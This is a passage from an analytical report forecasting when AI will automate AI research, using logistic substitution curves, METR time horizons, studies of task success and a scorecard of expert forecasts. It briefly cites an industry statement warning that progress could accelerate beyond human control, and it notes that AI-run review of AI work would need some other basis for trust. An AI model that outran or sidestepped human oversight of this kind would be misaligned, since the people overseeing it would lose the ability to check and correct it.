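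Compute is also growing. Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. Revenue could keep this going, because better AI earns more, which pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in 2026. But much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has grown tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Once Anthropic dominates the total, combined growth can't keep accelerating unless Anthropic's own growth does.

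According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how close any of them is to slowing research.

Progress also slows, more gradually, as the remaining problems get harder. In the standard economic model of this, the long-run growth rate of software efficiency equals the growth rate of research input divided by β, which here measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. If β is 0.5 and research input doubles every year, software efficiency eventually quadruples every year. For it to grow 16-fold every year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, research input would have to quadruple every year.

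A one-time increase in uplift therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and uplift has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Under Amdahl's law, uplift can keep growing as long as AI's share of the work keeps approaching 100%. If the share levels off at 80%, uplift stops at 5x and the speedup gradually fades.

The time people spend on instructions and review sets a similar limit. If it stays at a tenth of the original hours, uplift can never exceed 10, so the feedback weakens just when it would be strongest under the equation above. AI could take over the review too, but the company would then need some other reason to trust the results.

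New work for people flattens the curve in a way that is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Suppose that new tasks, which people do at first, add a fraction n to the total work each year. They dilute AI's share, so

df/dt = k f(1 − f) − n f

This is still a logistic curve, but its slope is k − n and it levels off at 1 − n/k. If k is 1 per year and n is 0.2, AI's share levels off at 80%, even though AI eventually takes over every task. The amount of work AI does keeps growing throughout. People still do the last fifth of research because they keep finding other things to do, but a forecaster who fitted a curve to AI's share might conclude that AI couldn't do that fifth.

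It is unclear whether the curve will steepen or flatten overall. Kwa's full equations include feedback, which steepens it, and slower compute growth and increasingly difficult software, which flatten it. These effects nearly cancel until the automated share reaches 90%, but the flattening then delays 99% by more than a year. The cancellation depends on guessed values, so it is a weak reason to trust a constant slope. Forecasts for the last tenth of the work need much wider margins of error than forecasts for the first half.

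### Pauses

OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in the summer of 2026 was too short to change the forecast dates much. Even if it had stopped all progress, every later date would have moved by only two weeks. The effect would be larger on a trend fitted to closely spaced data. If two readings are six months apart, losing two weeks of progress between them makes the slope about 8% too low.

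Longer pauses are a real possibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement by leading figures in the industry, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They warn of a real risk that progress accelerates beyond human control, and say that society "may need the option to buy time". They also acknowledge that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down.

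The effect of a pause on AI's share would depend on what stopped. If companies stopped training stronger models but still used the ones they had, researchers could keep learning what to delegate, and the share would rise for some time before leveling off. A rule that people must approve more of the agents' work would lower AI's share directly. A curve plotted against effective compute can account for the first kind of pause if the forecaster knows when it will start and end. No version of the logistic model can predict those dates, because they depend on politics and on what goes wrong.

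### What the older takeovers shared

Some of these forces also shaped earlier technology takeovers. New technologies have usually improved while they spread, as producers gained experience and costs fell, and their earnings paid for more capacity. AI revenue now pays for chips, a recent example of the reinvestment that Peterka described in the 1970s. Scarce capital also slowed some takeovers, such as the surfacing of American roads, which took decades. The last users were often the hardest to convert because the new technology suited them least.

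AI works on its own successor more directly than earlier technologies did. A basic oxygen furnace made steel, some of which may have gone into other furnaces, but it did not design them. Learning from experience also tended to slow down as an industry matured, whereas AI's contribution to research could grow until it does nearly all of the work. None of the 17 substitutions that Fisher and Pry fitted tests this feedback loop, so their fairly constant slopes are little evidence of whether it will bend the curve.

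The historical cases are partial precedents for AI research, where people have to check the AI's work and can move on to new kinds of work themselves. Miners still ran and repaired the machines that cut the coal, but they didn't have to check that each ton was coal. Most of the other cases involved furnaces, fuels or vehicles, which could not move on to new kinds of work.

Outside events such as wars and oil shocks interrupted earlier substitutions, but shares often returned to their old paths afterwards. A pause in AI would be different if companies or governments chose it because the technology was advancing too fast. The nearest precedent is nuclear power in the United States, where public fears and tighter rules added to the industry's other troubles, and growth fell short of even the cautious logistic forecast.

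## Do other forecasting methods do better?

Forecasters who distrust a curve fitted to AI's share of the work have two main alternatives. They can extrapolate METR's time horizon, or they can rely on expert judgment and the targets AI companies set for themselves. The dates for some of these forecasts have passed, so we can check them.

### Measuring a time horizon

METR pays experienced engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to complete tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from how long the task takes people. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

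An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

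METR does not fit a logistic curve to this trend because it sees no sign of a slowdown that could indicate a ceiling. A horizon is also a length of time, so it has no natural maximum, unlike a share.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

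Each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent models are well past 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain their fast progress.

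### From a horizon to automated research

To turn this trend into a date for automated research, a forecaster must decide how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace researchers, and nobody knows the right length. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon would be enough even for coding, which is one reason it added other methods in August 2026.

The forecaster must also decide whether the doublings will keep coming at the same pace. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours on November 20, 2026, and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The dates below show what happens if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more:

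| Required horizon | Doublings get faster | Constant pace | Doublings get slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work year (2,000 hours) | March 2028 | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 100 work years | January 2029 | July 2030 | July 2033 |

In the first column, the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. A small change in the pace of doubling hardly affects the date when the horizon reaches one work year, but it moves the date for 100 work years by more than four years. A parameter of this kind can move the AI Futures Model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. In a note for METR, Kwa doubts that anyone could measure horizons well enough to settle the parameter's value. By comparison, switching from a logistic to a Gompertz curve moved the dates fitted to the labs' figures by at most nine months.

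The horizon on METR's tasks is also much longer than the horizon on real work. OpenAI's unaided success rates in October were 46% on delegated tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each rate at the middle of its time range, a logistic curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, one eighteenth of a work week. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. This horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is fast but slower than the growth of METR's horizon.

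Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap at 80% success. Horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a benchmark horizon as a real one. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about 18 months. The growth in the gap that Naam reports between June and October is more serious because it means the projected growth rate is wrong too.

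METR has never presented the horizon as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the people it times know no more about the project than a new employee would. In its November update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) similarly reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

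### Crashing waves and rising tides

Even if the horizon grows steadily, AI could take over work suddenly or gradually, depending on how sharply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the rate drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0% over a narrow range of lengths, agents will quickly go from failing to succeeding at one group of tasks after another as the horizon grows. If the rate falls slowly, they will get a little better at all tasks at once.

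Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call these two patterns crashing waves and rising tides. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the O\*NET database, covering jobs from management to law, and had over 40 AI models attempt examples of them. People who had done the jobs gave the answers more than 17,000 ratings from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success at 7 or above, meaning a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

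The results showed a rising tide. Making a task ten times longer lowered the logit of success by only 0.31. Starting from a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of less than 8 percentage points, and on the same line a task a thousand times longer would still have a success rate of 37%. Newer models did better by about the same amount at every task length.

This result lets us connect time horizons to the logistic substitution model. Let T be the length of a task, H the 50% horizon, p the success rate, and b the drop in the logit for each tenfold increase in length. Then

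ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₁₀(H/T)

If H grows exponentially and b stays fixed, the success rate on tasks of any given length follows a logistic curve over time. Its slope is

k = b × (number of tenfold increases in H per year)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, H grows almost exactly tenfold a year, so k equals b. With b at 0.31, the success rate takes 14 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The OpenAI figures for October give a b of about 1.5, five times as steep, and a takeover time of 2.9 years. The same horizon trend can therefore mean a gradual or a rapid change, depending on b, which a forecast that reports only the horizon omits.

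For AI research, the steeper slope is probably the better guide, although researchers' choices about what to delegate affect it. Mertens and colleagues studied a broad range of office work and mostly single written answers, while research agents must complete many dependent steps. They also found that slopes varied a lot between kinds of job. In about a quarter of them, success clearly fell as tasks got longer, by up to 0.93 for each tenfold increase in length. In the rest, they detected no decline.

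A rising tide can still be fast. On tasks of three to four hours, models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that models will succeed at 80% to 95% of most text-based tasks by 2029, and call this an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress continues. But the published success rates imply a takeover time of about nine years, which is longer than any in Kwa's range. A lab that needs superior work would see AI take over later than these projections suggest, because the fitted curves for a one-hour task give a 63% chance of a minimally sufficient answer and only a 28% chance of a superior one.

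### Experts and company targets

Company targets are partly forecasts and partly plans. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the first goal, did the work and graded the result itself, so its announcement of success is weak evidence about whether the second goal is realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a broader prediction that AI will surpass almost all people at almost everything shortly after 2027, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026).

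Independent forecasters often give probabilities instead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated a roughly 30% chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Quoting only the year leaves out the roughly 70% chance of a later date.

Several forecasts changed sharply after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolation, which extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is at each level of automation, gives late 2027. The logistic curve fitted to the work that Claude leads reaches 90% around February 2027,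 but leading 90% of tasks under supervision is a much less demanding milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Lifland and colleagues say the METR report is the biggest reason for their change. They take it to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. But if the total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's own speed-up would be only 1.24, within the range Greenblatt had expected before the report. So the new consensus depends heavily on a single uncertain measurement at one company.

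Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from the same report. Davidson moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realized, but only moderately towards expecting a self-sustaining explosion afterwards. The report is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would have stopped any large speed-up by now, but compute could still become the bottleneck later.

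The main forecasts that are still open define the event in very different ways:

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | June 2024 | Artificial general intelligence | By 2027 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI R&D automated | Late 2032 (median) |
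| Mertens and colleagues | March 2026 | 80–95% success on most text-based tasks | 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 2026 | AI R&D fully automated | About 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
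| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The five-year gap between Kwa's date and that of Lifland and colleagues is partly due to evidence that appeared after February. Kwa also made deliberately cautious assumptions, and the last few percent take years on the logistic curve.

### What has already come true

The best-documented test is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It described AI taking over coding and then research during 2027, the year its writers thought most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later.

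AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By August, the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

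The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The overall speed-up of 1.7 in METR's report implies that software progress is about 2.1 times as fast, if software accounts for about 63% of progress. On this measure AI is ahead of the scenario, by five months according to Lifland and colleagues. But it is behind on time horizons. A central version of the scenario's forecast had AI completing three-week tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026, while METR's latest horizon is about one week, and METR's headline figures require only 50% success. AI seems to have sped up research without being able to work alone for as long as the scenario's writers assumed would be necessary.

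Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that even the horizon is hard to extrapolate. In January 2026, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then raised it to more than 100 hours. The horizon was about 40 hours in late November, so the first forecast was too low and the second looks too high.

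A mechanical extrapolation would have done better than either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Doubling every 130.8 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, gives 34 hours a year later. Doubling every 196.5 days, the longer trend, gives 18 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

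| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI 2025 forecasting survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| AI 2025 forecasting survey | Combined revenue of leading AI companies in 2025 | About twice the prediction | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, April 2025 | Three-week horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Less than a week in November | Too fast |
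| OpenAI, October 2025 | Research intern by September 2026 | Announced in September | On time, by its own definition |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | METR's report implies 1.7 | Too slow |

Forecasters in 2025 tended to overestimate benchmark progress and underestimate revenue. In 2026, the experts' main error was underestimating how much AI was speeding up research. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave the reported speed-up less than a 4% chance three months before the report. In contrast, predictions based on benchmark horizons overestimated what agents could do inside companies.

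The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 correctly predicted that AI would automate coding and debugging first. Their doubts about AI forming hypotheses may prove too cautious, since AI now designs some experiments more efficiently than experts do.

Agreement between methods has been a poor sign of accuracy. In an August update, the AI Futures Project estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Its forecasters found the similar results mildly encouraging, but the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three methods. In the same update, Lifland wrote that an earlier personal forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than their old model's date of December 2028. Less than three months later, the whole group expected AI to reach a more demanding milestone, surpassing human researchers, in 2027.
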